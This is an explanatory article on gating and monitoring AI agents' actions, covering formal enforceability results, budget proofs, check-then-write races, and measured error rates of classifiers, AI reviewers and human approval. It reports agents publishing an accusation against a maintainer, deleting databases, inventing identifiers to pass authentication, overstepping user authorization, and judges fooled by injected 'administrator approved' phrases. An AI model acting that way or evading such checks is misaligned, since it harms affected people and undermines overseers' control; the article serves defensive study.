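Restoring a backup cannot undo a published accusation. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, described such a case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then looked up information about him and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

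The agent's anonymous operator later said that they had set it up to contribute to scientific software, and had not asked for the post or read it before it was published. The agent could apparently publish to its blog without any check. It published the post within a day of the rejection, and anyone could read it immediately.

The agent later published an apology, a form of compensation that may have changed some readers' minds but couldn't reach everyone who had read the accusation. Taking the post down wouldn't have reached all of them either. A search engine or another AI system might also have stored the claims by then, and Shambaugh would have had no way of knowing.

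A reversibility rating would have put this post in the same class as a harmless post about plotting software, since both are publications. A gate would have to check the text for an attack on a named person to tell them apart.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases can't show how often agents cause such losses. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access in the same months and deleted nothing, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than about a lost draft. Companies may also keep quiet about their failures. If reports doubled next year, agents might be making mistakes more often, or twice as many people might be using them.

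Successful checks are even less visible. If Railway's software had refused the deletion, the agent might have asked for help, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it. Incident databases therefore contain failed checks but hardly any successful ones, so a failure rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

The reports are also weak evidence about causes. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. The reply lists rules the agent had broken, and some of it matches the known facts. But the language model wrote this explanation afterward, in response to an angry question, and it may not describe the process that led to the deletion. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be restored, which is much easier to check than why an agent acted.

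## What can a check guarantee before the action has happened?

For some rules, a mathematical proof can establish in advance how reliable a gate is, which incident reports can't show. Such a proof covers every sequence of requests an agent could make, including ones no tester has tried. Computer scientists worked out which rules allow such proofs long before language models were connected to email accounts.

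### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when it is about to break a rule. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Suppose the law firm's agent requests these calls in turn:

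1. Read the client's file.
2. Save some notes.
3. Email the notes to a stranger.

The monitor allows the first call and switches to its second state. It allows the next call too, then halts the agent when it tries to send the email.

A monitor of this kind can use only the steps so far and the step about to happen. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has broken it beyond repair after some number of steps i:

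σ ∉ P ⇒ for some i, no run that begins with σ[..i] is in P

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run.

The rule that every customer eventually gets an answer isn't a safety property. An agent that hasn't answered after a thousand steps might answer on the next one, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

A ban on revealing anything about the client's file isn't a safety property either. An email reveals something about the file if the agent would have written it differently had the file been different, and the monitor can't determine that from the single run it observes. The firm can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email once the agent has read the file, but this also blocks some harmless messages.

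A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties, because it can't stop the events that violate them. For example, it can't guarantee that a customer gets an answer within an hour, because time keeps passing after it halts the agent. It could enforce a limit of ten steps, since a halted agent takes no more steps, but halting the agent would still leave the customer without an answer.

Safety properties are at least easy to combine. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the firm can add a spending limit without changing its rule about email.

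### Holding back and adding actions

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker let monitors also suppress an action while the program continued, or insert actions of their own. They called a monitor that can do both an edit automaton. It can delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

| Power | What the agent requests | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Read file, email stranger, save notes | Read file |
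| Suppress | Read file, email stranger, save notes | Read file, save notes |
| Insert | Unlock account, edit address, finish | Unlock account, edit address, lock account |
| Hold back | Issue refund, record refund | Nothing until the second request, then both |

In the refund example, every refund must have an entry in the accounts. A run breaks this rule after the refund call and satisfies it again after the entry call, so the rule isn't a safety property, and a monitor that could only halt the run would have to block every refund. An edit automaton can report the refund to the agent as complete, hold it until the agent makes the entry, and then release both. If the agent never makes the entry, the shop never pays the refund.

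Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that this method works for a broad class of rules, which they call renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is in order. (The proof also assumes that software can test the rule and that doing nothing obeys it.)

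Some sensible rules fall outside this class. Suppose an agent must eventually lock every account it unlocks. It unlocks A, unlocks B, locks A, unlocks A, locks B, unlocks B, and continues this way forever. The agent obeys the rule, but at least one account is always open. A monitor that held back the actions until every account was locked would never release them.

Holding back an action also fails if somebody outside has to see it in the meantime. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. Insertion has limits too. For example, a monitor can't sign a document without the signing key.

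A gate that must decide before each irreversible action is weaker than an edit automaton. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties if it must never interfere with an agent that follows the rules. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An agent that pays and then confirms follows the rule, so the gate has to let the payment through. But the agent might never confirm, and the gate can't take the money back. Developers can sometimes avoid this by combining payment and confirmation in a single tool call, so that the agent can't pay without confirming.

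### The two guarantees side by side

The proofs about vehicles and the proofs about gates both hold for any primary controller, but they establish different things.

| | Vehicle with a trusted backup | Agent behind a gate |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The vehicle's state stays in the recoverable set | Every action that ran met a stated condition |
| What the proof assumes | An accurate model, a timely monitor and a recoverable starting state | A gate that evaluates the condition correctly |
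| What safety also requires | Rules that cover the relevant dangers | A condition that captures the harm, no route around the gate, and actions that do what the gate predicted |
| After one wrong decision | The next inspection may still come in time | An irreversible action is already final |

A gate can enforce a condition perfectly and still allow harm that the condition doesn't rule out. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. Requiring an identifier is of little use if the agent can invent one that works.

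Actions can also reach the outside by a route the gate doesn't cover. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some well hidden, and that the monitor's definition of sending must include them all. At PocketOS, a gate on the company's own database tools would have missed the deletion, because the agent went directly to the hosting provider.

An action may also do something nobody predicted. The script that was supposed to delete an old copy of a project followed links in that copy into the live project.

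The survey finds that runtime monitors for agents give guarantees that cover only one step or a short series of steps, whereas the guarantee for vehicles covers the whole future. A gate could offer the same guarantee for an agent that writes to customers only if somebody defined which states the agent can recover from.

### Proving a budget rule

The proof is short when the rule is about money. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One agent's purchase costs $45,000 and the other's costs $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget by itself, but together they cost $105,000. In the paper's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose actions to a central program, and only this program can change the shared record.

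Let B be the budget, sₙ the total spent after n requests, and aₙ₊₁ the amount of the next request. The central program starts with s₀ = 0 and allows a request only if

sₙ + aₙ₊₁ ≤ B

The claim is that sₙ ≤ B for every n. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, s₀ = 0, which is no more than B.
- Suppose that sₙ ≤ B. If the program allows the next request, the new total is sₙ + aₙ₊₁, and the check has just shown that this is no more than B. If the program blocks the request, the total stays at sₙ.

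The claim is therefore true at the start, and if it is true after n requests, it is also true after n + 1. In the example, the program allows the $45,000 purchase and then blocks the other because it would bring the total to $105,000.

The proof does not depend on why the agents made their requests. Sterling's general theorem has the same form. If the system starts in a state that satisfies its rules, every state it can reach also satisfies them, even if the agents hallucinate or an attacker controls what they propose.

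But the proof covers only the recorded total, which may differ from the money that has left the bank. If the bank adds a $300 fee to a payment that uses up the budget exactly, the company has overspent and the record doesn't show it. The program must also handle requests one at a time. If it read the total for both agents before recording either purchase, it could approve both.

Sterling's theorem doesn't protect against badly chosen rules, which the program would enforce as strictly as good ones. Sterling also recommends an extra layer of monitoring around each agent, because real software has bugs even when its design is correct.

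### Why the proof fails for a misleading email

Suppose the shop wants a gate to guarantee that its emails mislead nobody. The induction is still valid. At the start the agent has sent nothing, so it has misled nobody, and if the gate allows only emails that mislead nobody, this stays true after each email.

Software can check the budget by adding two numbers it already has, but to check the email it would have to predict what 4,000 people will believe after reading it. "Half price until Sunday" may be accurate and still mislead a customer who doesn't know that the shop doubled the price last week.

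Ray makes the same distinction between rules for an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Software can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap, or whether the assistant is trying to send something after the user revoked its access. Checking whether an email contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, and Ray assumes that only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can do that.

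A developer can get a statistical guarantee even with a fallible judge. The developer collects examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sets a threshold that catches nearly all of them. If an agent takes ten actions and the chance of any violation getting through must stay below 5%, the judge may miss no more than 0.5% of violations at each step. Ray proves a bound of this kind, assuming that future violations resemble the collected ones.

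Ray tried the method with 23 AI judges on 132 written instructions, of which 35 were attacks. With a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything, probably more because of the small sample than because of the judges. The method needs at least 19 example attacks to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a judge that misses nothing, and each calibration used only about half of the 35. At a target of 10%, one of the stronger judges missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

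Adding a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. Attackers who add such a phrase make future violations unlike the collected ones, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

The shop could also replace its rule with one that software can check exactly. The new rule might require every price in an email to match the price list and every recipient to be on the customer list. A gate can enforce this without exception and would have stopped the mailing with the wrong price. An email that passes can still mislead somebody, but the shop would know exactly what the gate had ruled out.

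### When the action is a program

When an agent writes and runs its own code, the gate has to check a program, and reading the program may not be enough to determine its effects. Rice's theorem (1953) states that for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No gate can always tell in advance whether a program will delete the customer database. Suppose one could, and it checked a program that first runs a calculation, which can't touch the database, and then deletes the database. The deletion happens only if the calculation finishes, so the gate's answer would reveal whether it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

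People can still check particular programs despite the theorem. For example, a two-line script that prints the date obviously deletes nothing. A gate can also block any program it can't classify, which is safe but means refusing some harmless ones. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a related result under strict mathematical definitions. If an AI system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, then a human can easily and provably solve some problems that the system can't, including some about verifying programs.

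Developers can make an agent's programs easier to check by restricting the language in which the agent writes them. If a program is just a list of tool calls with no loops, the gate can check each call in turn. One commenter in a discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that, for software in general, nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs if developers design their own to be verifiable.

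The gate's rules may need a restricted language too. Ray shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rules can raise, lower and test for zero two counters. The question becomes decidable if the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. Spending caps and bans on sending after a user has revoked access still fit these restrictions.

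In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the program obeys the rules. The receiver's software checks the proof before it runs the program. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is mechanical, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier. According to Schneider, compilers can produce the proofs automatically for some rules.

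Another approach is to limit what a program can reach instead of analysing it. A program without network access can't upload a file, whatever its code contains. One early form of sandboxing adds instructions to a program before it runs to keep it from using memory outside its own area.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, intercepts its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. The system makes the command's effects real only if they comply with a policy. Because the command has already run by then, the system can check what it did instead of predicting it.

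For example, suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the label "sensitive" moved with the copied data.

The recorded calls don't show which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. Like the law firm's ban on outside email, this rule is stricter than necessary but enforceable. Sistla and colleagues write the policies in Lean, a programming language with built-in proof checking, so they can prove facts about a policy, for instance that it never allows network access after an agent has read a sensitive file.

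In tests on two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that went through databases or background processes, where Tether can't follow the data and can only block access altogether. They also exclude attacks that broke no rule about data or permissions, such as a misleading email to an approved address.

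### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees of this kind to advanced AI systems generally. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

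The AI can remain a black box, like the primary controller of a vehicle. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure, and an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

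Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, while a level 3 model has passed a full audit by human experts. At level 5 no model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the budget rule, are at level 3. They accept that "harm" is vague and suggest looking for substitutes that are easier to define.

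In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Even if the shop proved an email harmless according to a model of its customers, it would still have to show that real customers behave like the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an AI that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the model is extremely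 accurate.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is cautious. For example, a model might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Vehicle engineers do something similar when they allow for any level of grip between a wet road and a dry one.

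In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that such cautious models could be useful for the most important problems. Another commenter asked how anyone would build one of human psychology, which seems to me the harder objection to answer. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to an email would include some way for any email to mislead somebody, so the gate would block them all. Ammann's reply is convincing for a closed system whose designers know what can happen in it, but much less convincing for a mailing to 4,000 strangers.

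Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, suggested in the same discussion that gatekeepers should let an AI's output affect the world only if it comes with a valid proof. For machines that make DNA, a gatekeeper would only have to check that a new sequence is on a list that a safety board has approved, rather than judge whether the sequence is dangerous. This needs no model of biology, but it rules out every useful sequence that the board hasn't considered yet.

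Hatfield-Dodds called the whole programme "vaporware" in early 2025. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old, and that ARIA, a British research agency, and others were funding projects that would test the programme. Since then, researchers have built parts of the approach for narrow settings. Tether combines hand-written rules with a model of what commands do to files and networks, and Sterling has applied Agentic Redux to medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws.

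Bensalem and colleagues propose combining several probabilistic guarantees instead of seeking one complete proof. If three layers of checks each have a 99% probability of working, the probability that all three will work is at least 97%, even if their failures are related. The researchers haven't yet solved how to estimate those probabilities for agents whose circumstances keep changing.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions with the safety of a whole task at scale.

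### The gap between check and commit

A correct check can still fail if the facts change before the action takes effect. Suppose a manager approves a refund in the evening and the agent issues it the next morning. If a colleague has refunded the customer in the meantime, the shop pays twice.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a test system called ShiftGuard, which runs 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, including deleting a file, granting a role, and promoting a snapshot of data. While an agent's request is waiting, another program changes something. The change may make the action unsafe, for example if the snapshot fails validation, or it may be harmless, such as an update to the snapshot's audit record.

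The researchers first tried checking the data and then writing to the database in a separate step. When they forced the change to happen between the check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. Five of the test's eleven equally common conditions involved a dangerous change, which is the same share, so the separate check missed every dangerous change and did no better than no check.

When changes instead arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because it typically took less than a millisecond and a change rarely fell inside the gap. But a gate that waits for a person leaves a gap of minutes or hours. Even a delay of 0.3 seconds between the agent's reading and its writing can matter in a busy system. With that delay and 16 other programs making mostly dangerous changes, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe.

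A database can check the condition as part of the write, so no other program can change the record in between. The database receives a single instruction, such as "mark this snapshot as promoted if it has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet". Checks of this kind let through no unsafe writes on the conditions the researchers had declared in advance.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two forms of this check. A version check blocks the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it, while a condition check tests only the facts that make the action safe. When a change was harmless, the version check blocked the write in 80% of cases and the condition check never did.

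The version number has to come from the software's own record of what the agent read. When the researchers used the number in the agent's request instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record, so the check passed.

The condition check, however, allowed the unsafe write in every trial of five hazards that the stated conditions didn't mention, including an approval that expired and a quota that ran out. The version check blocked the write for three of these hazards, because they changed the record itself, but missed the two that happened elsewhere in the database.

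A version check therefore gives some protection against dangers nobody thought of, but it also causes many unnecessary refusals. Those refusals may be acceptable for a rare and destructive action, such as deleting a database, but probably not for routine updates.

Adding a missing condition doesn't always solve the problem either. One of the five hazards was deleting a file that other records had started to use. The researchers added a check for such records, but it failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding one at the same moment, because the unfinished change wasn't yet visible to the check. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first solved this by making one wait for the other, and raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

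The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it repeats the unsafe request. Agents repeated it after 48.2% of blocks when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. They did so after 1.6% of blocks when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The gate would have to block the repeated requests too.

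A database can check only the facts it holds. If a separate service manages permissions, somebody may revoke a permission just after the service has confirmed it. When the researchers forced this to happen, the agent's write still went ahead. They suggest that the service issue a token for its decision and that the database validate the token as it writes. An email quoting the shop's prices can't be protected this way, because the receiving mail server can't consult the price list before it accepts the message. The shop can check the price immediately before sending, but an employee might still change it a moment later.

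## How many bad actions do gates stop, and at what cost?

A gate that only compares a price with a price list can be right every time. Most gates on working agents check things that are harder to determine, such as whether a command is dangerous or whether the user wanted it, so they let some harmful actions through and block some harmless ones. Developers have begun to publish these error rates, mostly for coding agents and usually for their own products.

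### Rules, judges and people

Developers build gates from fixed rules, a second AI model that acts as a judge, or a person's approval, and often combine them. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time but covers only the conditions somebody wrote down. A judge model can handle requests nobody foresaw, but it can misinterpret them or be tricked. A person may have information that no software has, but people are slow and get tired.

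*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that combines nine fixed rules, a search for passwords and other sensitive values, and a small statistical model that estimates risk. It can allow the agent's plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision. A decision typically takes 0.2 milliseconds. GPT-4o, acting as a judge on the same 200 difficult cases, took about 1.2 seconds. It was also more accurate, with a score of 0.956 against 0.881 on a scale that combines missed dangers and false alarms. A person asked to confirm a plan needs at least several seconds and may not answer until the next morning.

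Developers also have to decide what happens if the gate breaks. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises them to block the action if a review times out. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* instead let a call through if their own code crashes. That avoids unnecessary refusals in a test, but when the action is irreversible, a bug can let it through unchecked.

### What coding agents do by default

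Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would let an AI classifier decide instead. Users who had chosen another setting kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how actions are checked before they run. Read-only tools run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, because version control can usually reverse them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage is a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that stage flags a request, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

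The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person to decide, or ends the session if nobody is available.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. By default, a person must approve any action beyond those limits. Users can instead choose Auto-review, in which a second agent decides. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative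 after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer doesn't examine routine actions inside the sandbox. Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's software don't get this reviewer automatically, so they have to add their own checks or mark the tools that need a person's approval.

### How often AI judges are wrong

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find.

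| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also overrules some correct alarms. The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

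OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a set of artificial cases. It also denied 99.3% of actions in which planted text had led the agent to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering. They think this was mainly because the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny. Artificial cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so these figures don't prove that either company has the better gate. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

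A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough idea of how much a judge adds. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83% with one, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. No attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

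### Fixed rules, specific and general

A gate can improve an agent's work as well as its safety. The airline booking tools in *Reason Less, Verify More* would carry out a forbidden cancellation without reporting an error, and 78% of the agent's failures were silent mistakes of this sort. Adding four fixed rules raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small model, from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat of the test with 15 attempts per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking a forbidden change kept the database correct, so the agent could still complete the task correctly.

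The rules varied greatly in quality. The cancellation rule was right about all 161 calls it blocked, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage rule were needed for a correct solution. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes, the gates didn't help, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers tested the airline rules on tasks they could see while designing the gates, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

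More general rules cause far more false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five rules on recordings of agents under attack. Each rule requires prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent and 71.8% of 483 attacks in another collection, where the harm builds up over several steps. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

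The false alarms came largely from how the recordings were structured. In the first collection, the user speaks only at the start, so the recordings never show a user approving a proposed action. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action. On banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because harmless banking tasks often involve payments too. Kekatos and colleagues consider the overall false alarm rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using such rules to select runs for human review.

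A rule that flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records did better than flagging every transfer. It reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. However, an attacker could evade the rule in 94% of the flagged runs by planting a single line that looked like an account record. The researchers stopped this by trusting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had requested, which didn't change the detection or false alarm rates.

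The researchers replayed recordings, so they couldn't observe what an agent would do after a block, but they could check when the alarms came. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. A gate could still have acted in both cases. In the remaining attacks, no rule fired.

### How the cost grows with the task

Checking by a second model also costs money. In the simulated customer service that Sah and colleagues studied, adding a planner and a checker multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2. It multiplied the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process and developers pay for, by 2.0 to 2.8.

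Token use rises faster because the model processes the whole conversation again on each call, and the conversation now includes plans, criticisms and rejected requests. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the total grows with the square of the number of turns, so twice as many turns use about four times as many tokens. With planning and checking, one model used an average of 130,000 tokens on an airline task, but the 5% of runs with the highest use each took at least 355,000.

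The checks also delayed success. Without them, the larger model completed 16.0% of airline tasks within five turns, compared with 9.3% when the checker knew the airline's policy. By the end, the two versions were about equal, at 22.7% and 23.3%. In a separate test on shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and longer limits did not raise it further.

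The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden requests, but agents rarely completed more than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. A high catch rate for single actions can give weak protection over a whole task. If an agent makes ten forbidden requests and the gate has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. This is a good reason to stop an agent after several denials, as Claude Code and Codex do.

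*Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends checking whole plans for this reason, but notes that nobody has independently replicated the study. Both models were also small, so the drawbacks may be less severe for today's best models.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate gate produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a gate misses 10% of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the others. It stops 9 harmful actions a day but also blocks about 100 harmless ones, so only 9 of its about 109 alarms, or 8%, are real.

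If p is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When p is small, the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alarms that are real much more than the miss rate m does. Halving m to 5% would raise that share only from 8.3% to 8.7%, while halving f to 0.5% would raise it to 15%.

This explains why Anthropic accepts more misses from its second stage. If the same 10 actions in 10,000 were harmful, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions a day, and about 1% of the actions it blocked would be harmful. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions a day, and 17% of blocked actions would be harmful, but the gate would miss about one more harmful action each day.

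The general rules in the replay would do much worse. If one run in a thousand contained an attack that would otherwise succeed, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

False alarms do little harm if the agent can simply find another way to do its task, but they do more if each one interrupts a person, who may also start to assume that every alarm is false.

### When a check is worth its cost

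A check is worth having if the harm it prevents costs more, on average, than the check and its false alarms. Let H be the loss from a harmful action that gets through, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and k the cost of running the check once. The check pays for itself if

p(1 − m)H > k + (1 − p)fB

If each check by the gate in the example costs one cent and each false alarm wastes $5 of somebody's time, the right-hand side is about 6 cents per action. Since p(1 − m) is 0.0009, the check is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than about $67.

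H depends on how easily the action can be undone. If a programmer can undo a bad edit in five minutes, H is perhaps $5, and the check costs more than it saves. If the agent deletes the only copy of work worth $10,000, H is $10,000, and the check saves an average of $9 per action and costs 6 cents. With a good backup, the same deletion might cost $50 to repair, which isn't quite enough to justify the check.

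A developer can also make one judge stricter for irreversible actions. Suppose the judge estimates the probability that a particular request is harmful. Blocking is the cheaper choice when that probability is greater than

B / (B + H)

If B is $5, the judge should block a repairable action that could cost $50 only if it is at least 9% likely to be harmful. It should block the $10,000 deletion if the probability of harm is above 0.05%. Few judges can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so it may be simpler to require approval for every such deletion.

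These formulas use averages. A company that couldn't survive a particular loss should be more cautious than they suggest.

### What people approve

Hossain and colleagues assign a penalty of 0.3 to asking the user for confirmation and 1 to blocking a plan. On their 200 difficult cases, NEXUS blocked 30 of the 71 plans that it should have blocked, let 6 through and referred the other 35 to the user. About half of the most dangerous plans therefore depended on the user's answer. NEXUS also stopped 16 of the 35 plans that it should have allowed, 13 of them with needless requests for confirmation.

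Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this isn't necessarily careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

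Because people got used to the prompts, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic, which paid for the study, also had a reason to want its classifier to do better. But the gap is large, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

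Reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's example at 30 seconds each would take a person six hours. Many users avoid this work by approving whole classes of commands in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to do this, mostly ones that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

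At $60 an hour, a 30-second review costs 50 cents. If one action in a thousand is harmful and a careful reviewer catches 90% of those, the review pays for itself when a harmful action would lose more than about $560, ignoring mistaken refusals. That threshold rises to about $3,700 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% and to $10,000 for one who catches 5%. Human approval therefore makes most sense for a few serious actions that people have time to examine.

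### What a reviewer needs to see

People seem to judge plans more critically than commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because a plan is easier to understand than a line of code. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't prove that they would notice danger in a plan.

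Amazon Web Services recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that a reviewer see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, with the main points easy to find. The action alone doesn't give the reviewer enough information, and raw logs are too long to read.

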